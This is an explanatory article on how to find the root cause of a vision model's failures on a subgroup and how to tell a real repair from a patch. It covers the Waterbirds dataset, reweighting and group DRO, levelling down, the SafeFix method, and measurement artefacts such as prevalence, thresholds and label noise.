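# Finding the root cause of a vision model's failures on a subgroup, and checking that it was removed

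## What is the root cause of a subgroup failure, and what is a patch?

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as the kind of bird in a photograph or the probability that a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart. Developers train the network on labelled images, then test it on images it has not seen. They usually report an average over the test set, which can be good even when the model does very poorly on some part of the data. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) reviews medical cases, including chest X-ray models that do worse on women than on men for some diseases. Someone who finds such a failure can retrain the model until its score on that part of the data rises, or look for what made the score low, but these are often different tasks.

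### The basic terms

A *subgroup* is a part of the data that shares a stated attribute, such as the patient's sex, the make of the scanner or the background of the photograph. A *slice* is a set of similar images on which a model does unusually badly or well, whether or not anyone has labelled what they share. Comparing slices can reveal failures that comparing subgroups does not. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on about 223,000 chest X-rays. Its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across subgroups taken from the available annotations, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 slices found by a clustering algorithm. Some of the wider spread across slices may come from the disease being far more common in some of them (from 8% to 61% of images). But sensitivity, the share of diseased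 patients whom the model detects, does not depend on how common the disease is, and it ranged from 0.10 to 0.98.

A *performance gap* is the difference in a stated metric between a subgroup and a comparison group. The metric has to be stated because the direction of the gap can depend on it. The same heart model detected 60% of the enlarged hearts among Black patients and 47% among all patients, but its accuracy was lower for Black patients, at 0.83 compared with 0.87.

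*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the predefined group where it is least accurate. It is still a standard measure. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, uses it as the primary metric and also reports average accuracy. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models in *Change is Hard* and found that worst-group accuracy trades off against other desirable measures, such as worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are right).

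*Standard training*, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Every image has the same weight in the sum, so a group that makes up 1% of the images contributes 1% of the terms.

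### Waterbirds

The most common teaching example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to have a known flaw in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so the four groups differ greatly in size. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the 4,795 training images and waterbirds on water 22%, according to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026). Landbirds on water make up 4%, and waterbirds on land about 1%, or 56 images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

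Under standard training, the network classified every training image correctly, including those in the smallest group. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in training, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Such a failure barely affects the average, because a group that makes up 1.2% of the data and has 60% accuracy lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

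A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where the model is used. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds appear on a land background. By Bayes' rule, a land background therefore divides the odds of "waterbird" by 19, and a water background multiplies them by 19. This factor measures the strength of the correlation. In the balanced test set it is 1, so the background carries no information about the label.

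A *shortcut* is a spuriously correlated feature that a particular model uses to predict. The correlation itself is a property of the data, so a network could in principle train on Waterbirds and ignore the backgrounds. The dataset includes a pixel-level outline of each bird (*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, 2026), which lets an investigator move a bird from forest to lake without changing any of the bird's pixels. If the model's predictions change with the background, the background is a shortcut for that model.

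Yang and colleagues classify even this toy dataset, Waterbirds, as having a spurious correlation, an imbalance between backgrounds and an imbalance between classes. The model might fail on waterbirds on land because the land background suggests a landbird, because 56 images are too few to learn from, or because waterbirds are rarer than landbirds on any background. The score of 60.0% is consistent with all three explanations.

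### Defining a cause by what would change

A *root cause* is a factor in the data, the measurement or the training that, if changed while the rest is held fixed, would close all or a stated share of the gap. This definition is interventionist, meaning that it defines a cause as something one could change to change the effect. Anyone who claims to have found the root cause must therefore name the factor, the change to it and the share of the gap that the change should close.

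One testable claim is that the 95-to-5 split of birds across backgrounds in the training images causes the failure, and that retraining on the same birds split evenly would close at least four-fifths of the gap. "The background is to blame" is too vague to test in this way. If Δ₀ is the gap before the change and Δ₁ the gap after it, the share closed is (Δ₀ − Δ₁)/Δ₀. Measured against the average, Δ₀ is 37.3 points, so the claim fails if more than about 7.5 points remain. The claim should also require the weak group's own score to rise, because a gap can close when the better-off group gets worse, which Petersen and colleagues discuss as levelling down.

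The requirement is a stated share of the gap, rather than all of it, because training may be unable to remove some of it. Petersen and colleagues split a model's expected error in a group into a systematic part, a part that varies with the particular training sample, and an irreducible part that even the best possible model would have. More images of the group can shrink only the first two. If the inputs are less informative for one group than for another, a gap will remain even after every fault in training is fixed.

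The condition "with the rest held fixed" is hard to meet. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on choosing small training subsets, reports an experiment that comes close to this problem. Training on a random subset of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Matching the subset's group mix to that of the paper's own method, which has a larger share of birds on the "wrong" background, raised this to 63.7%, still below the method itself. The mix therefore matters, but so does the choice of images within each group. With the mix fixed, choosing difficult images gave 52.2%, while choosing easy ones gave 64.0%.

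A better mix of training images makes the background less informative, but it also makes the rare groups less rare. One way to separate these effects would be to cut all four groups to 56 images each, which would remove the correlation between bird type and background without adding any waterbirds on land. This would also shrink the training set drastically, so the test isn't perfectly clean. But if worst-group accuracy still rose, a shortage of waterbirds on land is unlikely to have been the main cause of the failure.

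### Several true answers at different levels

The question of why the model fails on waterbirds on land has at least three correct answers. The people who built the dataset put nearly all waterbirds on water. Training gave the network weights that let the background influence its prediction. And the failure shows up clearly only because the test set has enough of the rare combinations. If it had the training proportions, its 5,794 images would include about 68 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy near 60% on 68 images has a standard error of about 6 points.

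These replies are compatible, since each is about a factor that a different person could change. Someone assembling the data can alter the placement. An engineer who has a finished network and no say over data collection has to work on the weights. A hospital that buys the model can do neither, but it can demand a better test or send certain images to a human reader.

The useful level at which to describe a cause is the one where the person asking can make a change and check its effect. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives a medical example in which patients in different places reach the ultrasound scanner at different stages of a disease because referral policies are inconsistent. For a health authority, the useful cause is the policy. A developer with a fixed archive of scans can't change the policy, so it is more useful for them to consider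 which disease stages are missing. Bissoto and colleagues likewise match the response to the factor. If a slice differs in something clinically relevant, such as age or body-mass index, they suggest recalibrating the model for that slice. If the problem is an X-ray taken from front to back, which magnifies the outline of the heart, the short-term answer may be to take another image, which is a clinician's decision. If the factor is a confounder such as a pacemaker, they suggest retraining.

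### Location, association and cause

Much confusion about subgroup failures comes from treating three different statements as one.

| Statement | In Waterbirds | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location: the subgroup is where errors occur | Errors concentrate among waterbirds on land | Accuracy for each group |
| Association: a feature accompanies the errors | Misclassified waterbirds have land behind them more often than correctly classified ones | A comparison of right and wrong predictions |
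| Cause: the feature produces the errors | Land behind a waterbird makes the network answer "landbird" | A change of background with the bird held fixed |

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, devised a setting in which the attribute that defines the failing subgroup is not the cause of the failure. Their training data have a label, a feature that is spuriously correlated with the label, and a second attribute that splits the data into two subgroups. The feature agrees with the label in 95% of images in one subgroup and 80% in the other. On new data with the same proportions, a model that used only the feature would therefore be right 95% of the time in one subgroup and 80% in the other, a gap of 15 points, even though it never uses the attribute that defines the subgroups. On data where the feature and label are independent, the same model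 would score 50% in both subgroups, so the gap would disappear even though the model still relied entirely on the feature.

The numbers are modeled on a real case. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), Olesen, Weng and colleagues traced much of a gap between men and women to the chest drains visible on the X-rays. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a disparity between subgroups does not by itself justify aiming the remedy at those subgroups.

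Association is harder to separate from cause, because a strong association looks like an explanation. One of the worst slices in the study by Bissoto and colleagues contained many pacemakers, which they took to suggest that the model relied on them. They retrained with extra protection for that slice, and balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The gain is encouraging but weak evidence, because the evaluation had only 200 images, and an accuracy near 70% on that many images already has a standard error of about 3 points. The slice also differed from the rest in its X-ray view and in how readily the model gave positive answers, so even a statistically reliable gain would not show that pacemakers caused the failures. Bissoto and colleagues write that their associations do not establish causal mechanisms.

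Jones and Glocker point out that for any training set, one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit the observations equally well. More tables drawn from the same data therefore won't show which account is right. An investigator needs either an assumption from outside the data or an experiment that changes something.

### What counts as a patch

A *patch* is a change that raises the subgroup's score without a tested explanation of why the score was low. Whether a change is a patch depends on this evidence, not on the technique, so the same retraining method can be a patch in one project and a repair in another.

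Reweighting gives some groups more influence in training. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled the four Waterbirds groups equally often, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0%, while average accuracy fell by about two points. (The baseline is higher than 60.0% because they searched over more training settings.) There is good reason to think that this reached the cause. The groups are defined by bird type and background, so equal sampling makes land and water equally common behind each kind of bird, and the factor of 19 falls to 1. But the 88.0% alone doesn't show whether the network stopped using the background or still relies on it and only got better at the rare combinations.

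A patch can still be a good fix, because sometimes the cause is that training included too few members of the subgroup. Petersen and colleagues explain that the best decision rule for the small group may differ from the majority's, and the model either cannot represent both rules or has too few examples to learn the second. Adding images of the group, or giving them more weight, then addresses the cause. An engineer who did this without any diagnosis would get the same benefit as one who had spent a month on it, but would have no grounds for expecting the same remedy to work next time. In a study of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, Petersen and colleagues raised the share of women in a training set of fixed size, and results improved slightly for both women and men, which a simple under-representation explanation would not predict.

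A patch can also be useful while the root cause is still unknown. Bissoto and colleagues found slices with high error rates that no recorded factor explained, and they recommend sending patients in those slices to a specialist while the search for a cause continues. That seems plainly right, because the errors can be missed diagnoses.

### The order of inquiry

A search for the root cause works best when it starts with the checks most likely to end it. The investigator first checks the measurement, because faulty labels, a small sample or a poorly chosen metric can create a gap that no change to the model would remove. If the gap remains, they list the candidate causes and what they would expect to see if each were true, before looking at so many images that any explanation seems to fit. They then look for features that the failing images share. These are only associations, but they shorten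 the list. To test whether the model depends on a suspected feature, the investigator changes it, holds the rest of the image fixed and sees whether the output changes. Looking for where the failure arises inside the network is worthwhile only after this test, because the investigator has to know what to look for. The location matters most to someone who plans to repair the network itself.

The last step is verification, which requires more than measuring the original gap again. *CIFA* (2026), a protocol for auditing face-analysis models, calls for an audit, a mitigation, and then the same audit again, and treats smaller disparities as a sign of success. Both a patch and a repair could pass that check. To tell them apart, the investigator has to test the causal claim's prediction on data where the suspected cause is equally common in the groups being compared, and confirm that the model's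 answers no longer change when the feature changes.

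## What does retraining on the subgroup do when the cause is unknown?

An engineer who knows only that a model does badly on images of women can still retrain it with more emphasis on those images. The standard methods need a group label for each training image, but they can be run with any grouping, even one unrelated to the cause of the failure. How well they work depends heavily on which grouping the engineer chooses.

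### Resampling and worst-group optimisation

*Resampling* draws the training images so that each group appears equally often. If Lⱼ(θ) is the average loss over the images of group j, and there are k groups, the network then minimises

(1/k) Σ Lⱼ(θ)

In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land now has a weight of 1/(4 × 56), about 21 times its weight of 1/4,795 under standard training. Each landbird on land has about a third of its former weight. *Subsampling* reaches the same balance by discarding images until every group is the same size as the smallest.

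*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is worst:

min over θ of maxⱼ Lⱼ(θ)

During training, group DRO repeatedly increases the weight given to groups with a high loss. This can fail in large networks. If the network fits every training image almost perfectly, even the worst group's training loss is close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues ran into this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group was blond men. Standard training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which stopped the network from fitting every image, group DRO reached 86.7% and standard training 37.8%.

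The simpler methods, resampling and subsampling, do nearly as well as group DRO. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared them on two image and two text datasets. Worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% for standard training, 78.4% for resampling, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for group DRO.

Their subsampling run on Waterbirds cut each of the four groups to 56 images, which was in effect the test suggested earlier. With only 224 training images, worst-group accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.1%, with standard deviations of about one point. (The baseline is well above 60.0% because they chose the training settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data.) The rise suggests that the main cause was the correlation between birds and backgrounds, rather than a shortage of waterbirds on land. However,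 the network had already learned general visual features from another dataset, so the result doesn't show that 224 images are enough to train a network from scratch.

In all these experiments, the researchers built the groups by crossing the label with a feature they already knew to be misleading. They also needed that knowledge to choose the final model. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

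### Model patching

In *Model Patching*, Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to go beyond reweighting. They first trained a CycleGAN, an image generator that learns to translate between two sets of images without matched examples. For Waterbirds, it learned to turn waterbirds on water into waterbirds on land, and the reverse. They then trained the classifier on the original and translated images, penalizing it when its predictions differed between versions of the same bird.

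Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.1%, compared with 83.8% for group DRO. On photographs of skin lesions, where about half the benign images and none of the malignant ones showed a coloured bandage, it was 77.5%, compared with 65.0% for group DRO. When Goel and colleagues skipped the translation step and applied the same penalty to unmatched pairs of images from the two subgroups, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was at most 74.2%, barely above the 72.7% of standard training. The gain therefore seems to have come from changing the background while keeping the bird.

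Despite its name, the method is closer to a repair than to a patch in the sense used here, because its subgroups are defined by the suspected cause. It doesn't help find that cause. Earlier work had already pointed to the bandages, and the backgrounds were a known property of Waterbirds.

### Retraining where the gap is visible

Alloula and colleagues tested what happens when the groups are based on the visible gap instead. In the setting described earlier, S is the attribute that defines the subgroups, and A is the misleading feature, which agrees with the label Y in 95% of one subgroup and 80% of the other. In their test data, all eight combinations of Y, A and S are equally common. They created this setting in three existing image datasets and one existing text dataset by colouring the images or selecting examples.

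| Dataset | Label Y | Feature A | Attribute S |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA, celebrity faces | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling |
| Civil Comments, online comments | Toxicity | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

After standard training, accuracy differed between the S subgroups by 3 to 12 points on validation data with the same proportions as the training data. Overall accuracy was 9 to 25 points lower on the balanced test data than on the validation data, because the models had learned to use A as a stand-in for Y. An engineer who had recorded S but not A would see the gap between the S subgroups and would probably retrain on S.

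Alloula and colleagues did this with four methods: resampling, group DRO, a method that gives each subgroup its own final classifier, and one that pushes the network to represent images from different subgroups in the same way. They tried up to 15 groupings per method, averaged the results over three random seeds and trained 306 models in total.

Grouping by S lowered AUC on the balanced test data in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and method, and had no effect in 4. The paper does not describe the other two. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The largest drop was 0.14, on MNIST.

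They also measured accuracy within each S subgroup. The table gives the averages over the four datasets for resampling and group DRO. The last column measures how far the reweighted training data remain from the balanced test data.

| Groups used in retraining | Lowest accuracy across S | Gap across S | Remaining divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 0.705 | 0.064 | 0.527 |
| S | 0.694 | 0.072 | 0.527 |
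| Random | 0.693 | 0.075 | 0.527 |
| A and Y | 0.779 | 0.032 | 0.113 |
| Y, S and A | 0.792 | 0.020 | 0.000 |

Balancing A against Y helped the weaker S subgroup the most. Balancing the S subgroups themselves did about as well as assigning examples to groups at random.

The difference between 0.705 and 0.694 is smaller than the standard deviation across seeds (about 0.025), so the table shows only that grouping by S did not help. The evidence that it did harm comes from the 16 AUC comparisons. The gaps are also noisy, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05, and about three-quarters of the average baseline gap comes from MNIST alone. The rise of 7 to 9 points in the lowest accuracy is much more reliable.

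### Why the wrong groups cannot help

Reweighting a group multiplies the influence of all its examples by the same factor, so it cannot change the proportions inside the group. Suppose the S subgroup with 95% agreement between A and Y receives a share w of the total weight, and the subgroup with 80% agreement receives the rest. The overall agreement is then

0.95w + 0.80(1 − w)

A agrees with Y in at least 80% of the training examples, however the subgroups are weighted. The agreement is 80% even in the second subgroup alone, so training only on that subgroup would still strongly favor the shortcut.

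Alloula and colleagues make this argument general with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. There are eight combinations of Y, S and A, each with a share of 1/8 in the test data. If pᵢ is the share of combination i in the reweighted training data, the divergence is

Σ (1/8) ln((1/8)/pᵢ)

The paper's formula has the divergence in the opposite direction, but its figures match the direction used here. Before any reweighting, the shares are 0.2375, 0.0125, 0.2 and 0.05, each for two of the combinations, and the divergence is 0.527. Most of it comes from the two rarest combinations, in which A and Y disagree in the subgroup with 95% agreement. The two S subgroups are already the same size, so resampling them leaves the divergence at 0.527, and no other weights for S would lower it.

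Grouping by A and Y gives each of the four combinations of feature and label a quarter of the weight. A and Y now agree in exactly half the weighted data, and the divergence falls to 0.113. It doesn't reach zero because most of the examples where A and Y disagree come from one S subgroup. A and Y now agree in 73% of the weighted data in one subgroup and 36% in the other, so a network that can detect S could still use A to help predict Y. Grouping by A, Y and S removes this remaining association and reduces the divergence to zero.

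Reweighting has to group the data by both the misleading feature A and Y, because the problem is how they occur together. Grouping by A alone also leaves the divergence at 0.527. The annotations can be fairly inaccurate, though. When Alloula and colleagues scrambled half the labels for the A and Y groups, the lowest accuracy across S was still 0.741, compared with 0.694 from perfect labels of S. An engineer with a limited annotation budget would do better to label a plausible cause roughly than to label the failing subgroup perfectly.

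Across the datasets and the two reweighting methods, the strength of the correlation between divergence and test performance ranged from 0.73 to 0.97. This fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Most groupings have a divergence of either 0.527 or close to 0.113, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between groupings that include both A and Y and groupings that don't.

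These results may not apply to every subgroup failure, because the data are semi-synthetic and their only fault is a spurious correlation. Alloula and colleagues did not study subgroups that are too small, diseases that look different in different patients, or labels that are less accurate for some groups. They also knew the test distribution, which is needed to calculate the divergence. They tuned the training settings for standard training and reused them for the other methods. This probably handicapped group DRO, which depended heavily on strong regularisation in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, and it may have exaggerated the harm relative to the baseline. It can't explain the differences between groupings, because they all used the same settings.

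Alloula and colleagues conclude that, without information about the cause, it may be better not to use these methods. That advice is reasonable if a shortcut is the likely cause. In the real chest X-ray case behind their design, balancing the data by sex had also failed to remove the gap. But if a subgroup fails because the model has seen too few examples of it, following this advice would mean not using the right remedy.

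### Levelling down

Retraining can also appear to succeed when it has helped nobody, because levelling down closes the gap by making results worse for the better-off group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes this to developers' usual practice of maximising accuracy while requiring equality between the groups. That requirement can be met either by improving results for the weaker group or by worsening them for the stronger one.

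*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) applied existing fairness methods to image classifiers on CelebA, including oversampling, adversarial training and direct penalties on the gap between groups. On average over 13 labels, every method lowered the accuracy of the worst-performing group. The gaps narrowed because the better-performing group lost even more accuracy.

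Their explanation starts from the same fact that troubled group DRO, which is that a large network makes almost no errors on its training images. The gap on the training set is therefore close to zero before anyone tries to reduce it. What remains on new images comes mostly from the part of the error that varies with the particular training sample. If V₁ and V₂ are the sizes of this part in two groups, then

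gap ≈ |V₁ − V₂|

A method that uses only training errors has no information about V₁ or V₂. It can still narrow the gap by making the classifier less accurate, for example by adding noise to training, because a classifier that predicts at random has equal error rates in every group.

The gap can also widen when a model becomes slightly more accurate for both groups. In one experiment, Zietlow and colleagues generated additional training images, which raised accuracy for the worse-performing sex from 85.7% to 85.9%. But the gap between the sexes in the share of positives that the model found grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so anyone judging by the gap alone would have rejected the improved model. They recommend judging a model by the accuracy of its worst group. It also helps to report each group's accuracy before and after retraining, so that readers can see which group's accuracy changed.

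Alloula and colleagues suggest that badly chosen groups may partly explain failures like these. Another experiment by Zietlow and colleagues gives this some support. They used 160,000 training images and four groups, formed by crossing sex with the label. Generating images for whichever group was weakest at the time raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, but lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points. Generating images without targeting a group left worst-group accuracy at 61.8%. But the argument about training errors applies to any grouping, so both explanations could be right.

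### Generating the missing cases

Retraining works best when the model fails on a subgroup because that subgroup is rare. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed *SafeFix* for this situation. Their pipeline labels each image with attributes such as hair colour. It flags an attribute value as a "rare-case bug" if it appears in less than 5% of the images and accuracy on those images is more than one point below overall accuracy. An image generator then adds the rare attribute to existing training images, keeping their outlines and labels. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, discards failed edits. The developer adds the remaining images to the training set and retrains the model.

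On CelebA, where the task was to recognise lipstick, the flagged values included red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. Adding 1,000 generated images raised overall accuracy from 90.7% to 91.7%, and the number of bugs fell from 10 to 4 when the edits combined all three attributes. On a dataset of ten kinds of everyday object, bugs fell from 13 to 7. With only 100 generated images, accuracy on objects made of fabric rose from 65.9% to 75.6%, while accuracy on objects photographed against rocks, which the edits did not target, stayed the same.

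One of their comparisons suggests that rarity alone is not a good reason to add images of a group. For a CLIP network, yellow hair and red hair were both rare, but only yellow hair was a source of errors. Adding images with yellow hair raised accuracy on that slice by 5.1 points, while adding images with red hair lowered accuracy on the red-haired slice by 0.8 points.

This kind of retraining should work when the model has seen too few examples of the slice. It should also work when the edited attribute is itself the shortcut, because each edit changes the attribute and keeps the label, as with the translated birds in model patching. It probably won't work when the attribute only accompanies the cause. For example, in the coloured digits of Alloula and colleagues, someone could make more examples of the weaker digit colour by recolouring digits from the other subgroup. The new images would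 keep their old backgrounds, which match the label 95% of the time, so the weaker subgroup would contain a stronger spurious correlation than before.

Whether collecting more data helps also depends on the cause of the failures. Zietlow and colleagues recommend gathering more images of the worst-performing group, while Idrissi and colleagues question the habit of collecting more data, because their networks did well when trained on only a fraction of the data. More images of a group help if the network has not learned what that group looks like. If the problem is a correlation, more images collected in the same way will contain the same correlation.

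The evaluation of SafeFix leaves considerable doubt about how much it repaired. Xu and colleagues found the bugs and measured the repair on the same validation images. The largest slice that can count as rare on CelebA has 1,000 validation images. At about 91% accuracy, the standard error for that slice is 0.9 points, nearly as large as the one-point threshold for a bug. An attribute value no harder than average would therefore be flagged by chance about one time in seven, and more often if its slice were smaller. Some of these false bugs would disappear after any retraining, even on unchanged data. Retraining the original model several times with different random seeds and counting the bugs each time would show how many do, but Xu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs.

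The gains on single slices are also small in absolute terms. After retraining with 10,000 generated images, the model classified 567 of the 621 red-haired validation images correctly, up from 559. The percentages for fabric objects could come from a slice of as few as 41 images, in which case the gain would be four images.

The evaluation also doesn't test why the accuracy rose. If hair colour had been a shortcut for lipstick, a repaired model should give the same answer when only the hair in a photograph changes. If the model had simply seen too few people with red hair, its errors on them should fall steadily as real photographs of them are added to the training data. Higher accuracy on the slice is consistent with both explanations, and also with a model that now relies on some other shortcut. The SafeFix generator already produces pairs of images that differ mainly in the edited attribute,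 so the first test would require little more than running the old and new models on those pairs.

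## Is the gap caused by the model or by the measurement?

A model can treat similar images from two groups the same way and still score differently on the two groups, because one contains more of the difficult images. The model can also seem to do worse on a group because that group's test labels contain more mistakes.

### A gap without different treatment

Suppose a model looks for a lung disease on chest X-rays. Among patients who have the disease, it detects 90% of those with a visible treatment device and 60% of those without one. These rates are the same for men and women. But 50% of the diseased men have a device, and only 30% of the diseased women. The model's sensitivity is then

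men: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75

women: 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.69

The gap is 6 points, although a woman with a device is as likely to get the right answer as a man with one. In general, the performance M of a model on group g is

M(g) = Σ P(v | g) × m(v, g)

Here v runs over the values of a feature (device or no device), P(v | g) is the fraction of the group with value v, and m(v, g) is the model's performance on those members. For sensitivity, both terms include only diseased patients. The identity holds for any metric that averages over a fixed set of images, but not for AUC, which compares pairs of images.

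The gap between groups 1 and 2 splits into two parts:

prevalence part = Σ [P(v | 1) − P(v | 2)] × (average of m(v, 1) and m(v, 2))

behaviour part = Σ (average of P(v | 1) and P(v | 2)) × [m(v, 1) − m(v, 2)]

In the example, the behaviour part is zero. If the model detected only 50% of diseased women without a device, sensitivity for women would fall to 62% and the gap would grow to 13 points. The prevalence part would be 0.2 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.55, or 7 points, and the behaviour part would be 0.6 × 0.10, or 6 points.

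Petersen and colleagues describe the same effect with age. If a model does poorly on elderly patients, and more of the women than the men are elderly, the model will appear to fail women in a comparison by sex. The part of the gap attributed to behaviour can therefore shrink when the investigator records another feature.

The model may still be at fault even when the prevalence part of the gap is large. The 6-point gap is the product of a 20-point difference in how common devices are and a 30-point difference in sensitivity between patients with and without a device. The model may be more sensitive when a device is present because it uses the device as a shortcut, or because patients with a device also have more advanced disease, which is easier to see. The split can't distinguish these explanations, which is why the drain-balanced test in the real chest X-ray case matters.

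Whether the gap is an artefact also depends on where the hospital will use the model. If female patients there have devices as rarely as in the test set, the model really will miss more of them. If devices are equally common among male and female patients there, the 6-point gap will not occur.

### Sample size, prevalence, thresholds and labels

Other features of the test can create a gap too, and they affect different metrics.

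| Source of the gap | Affected metrics | Metrics with little or no change |
|---|---|---|
| Few images in one group | All, in either direction | None |
| Disease more common in one group | Accuracy, precision | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC |
| One threshold for groups with different scores | Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy, precision | AUC within each group |
| Random errors in test labels | All, and especially sensitivity if the disease is rare | None |
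| Systematic errors in test labels | All, and they may hide a gap | None |

**Small samples.** The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of diseased patients in the group, not the group's total size. A gap between measured sensitivities of 75% and 69% exceeds twice its standard error only if the test set has at least about 450 diseased patients of each sex, or more than 5,000 patients of each sex if 8% have the disease. Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If ten groups of 100 images all have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74%.

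Published intervals can also be too narrow. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested networks on CheXpert and on a second X-ray dataset, MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, the sensitivity for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 71% for Black patients, with a 95% interval of 68% to 74%. That is about the width one would expect if the 897 scans of Black patients with effusion were independent. But the test set had about three scans per patient, and a model that fails on one scan of a patient will often fail on that patient's other scans.

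**Disease prevalence.** Accuracy and precision depend on how common a disease is, so they can differ between groups even when the model detects the disease equally well in both. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of the scans of White patients and 16% of the scans of Black patients show effusion. If a model had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) of 90% in both groups, its accuracy would be 85% for White patients and 87% for Black patients, while its precision would be 72% and 57%. The model would look worse for White patients by accuracy and worse for Black patients by precision. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem as long as the diseased patients in each group are similarly ill.

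**A shared threshold.** A model usually outputs a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the answer is "disease". If one group's scores tend to be lower, a shared threshold gives that group fewer detections and fewer false alarms. On MIMIC-CXR, Glocker and colleagues found that sensitivity for effusion was lower for Black patients than for White patients (79% compared with 84%), but so was the false positive rate (15% compared with 22%). The model distinguished patients with effusion from those without it about equally well in both groups. AUC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.91 compared with 0.89), and Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, was nearly the same (0.64 compared with 0.63).

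The network therefore separated diseased from healthy patients about equally well in both groups. The difference still matters to patients, because at that threshold the network is more likely to miss effusion in a Black patient. But a developer could address it by changing the threshold, without retraining the network.

**Wrong test labels.** Suppose a share ε of a group's test labels is wrong at random, independently of the model's mistakes, and the model's true accuracy is a. Its measured accuracy is then

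a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

A model that is right 90% of the time in every group would score 88.4% in a group with 2% wrong labels and 82% in a group with 10%. The effect on sensitivity can be much larger. If 16% of patients have a disease and 5% of the labels are wrong, about a fifth of the patients labelled as diseased are healthy. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90% would then have a measured sensitivity of 65%, while its measured specificity would fall by less than a point.

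Petersen and colleagues cite evidence that standard chest X-ray datasets have high levels of label noise, with the most in the oldest patients. They distinguish this random noise from systematic errors, such as doctors underdiagnosing a disease in women. A model trained on labels with systematic errors can learn those errors, and if the test labels contain them too, they won't lower the model's score. Equal test scores are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work equally well in both groups.

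Experts can check the labels by relabeling a random sample from each group without seeing the model's answers. If the label errors are random, this gives an estimate of ε, and the true accuracy is (measured accuracy − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Detecting systematic errors requires evidence that doesn't share the original bias, such as a biopsy, because a second reading by doctors with the same habits could repeat the mistake.

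### What even the best model would get wrong

Part of a gap can also come from the irreducible error described earlier. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the *Bayes-optimal* model generally performs unequally across groups. This model gives the true probability of disease for each input, so no model with the same information can predict better.

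For example, suppose some X-rays are clear, so the best possible answer is right 95% of the time, and others are ambiguous, so it is right only 60% of the time. If 20% of one group's images and 40% of another's are ambiguous, the best possible accuracy is 88% in the first group and 81% in the second. Without better information about the second group, the only way to close that gap completely would be to make the model less accurate on the first group (levelling down).

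Pfohl and colleagues then consider when a variable V *explains* a gap. Let R be the model's score, Y the true label and A the group. V explains the gap if, among cases with the same V, the scores and labels have the same joint distribution in every group:

{R, Y} ⊥ A | V

Which variable does this depends on how the groups differ. X is the model's input, such as an image.

| How the groups differ | What explains the gap if the model sees only X | What explains it for the best model that also knows A |
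|---|---|---|
| Different mix of inputs, same disease risk for a given input (covariate shift) | X, and also R if the model is optimal | X or R |
| Different disease frequency, same appearance of diseased and healthy cases (label shift) | Y | R |
| Different disease risk for a given input, for other reasons | None of X, Y and R in general | R |

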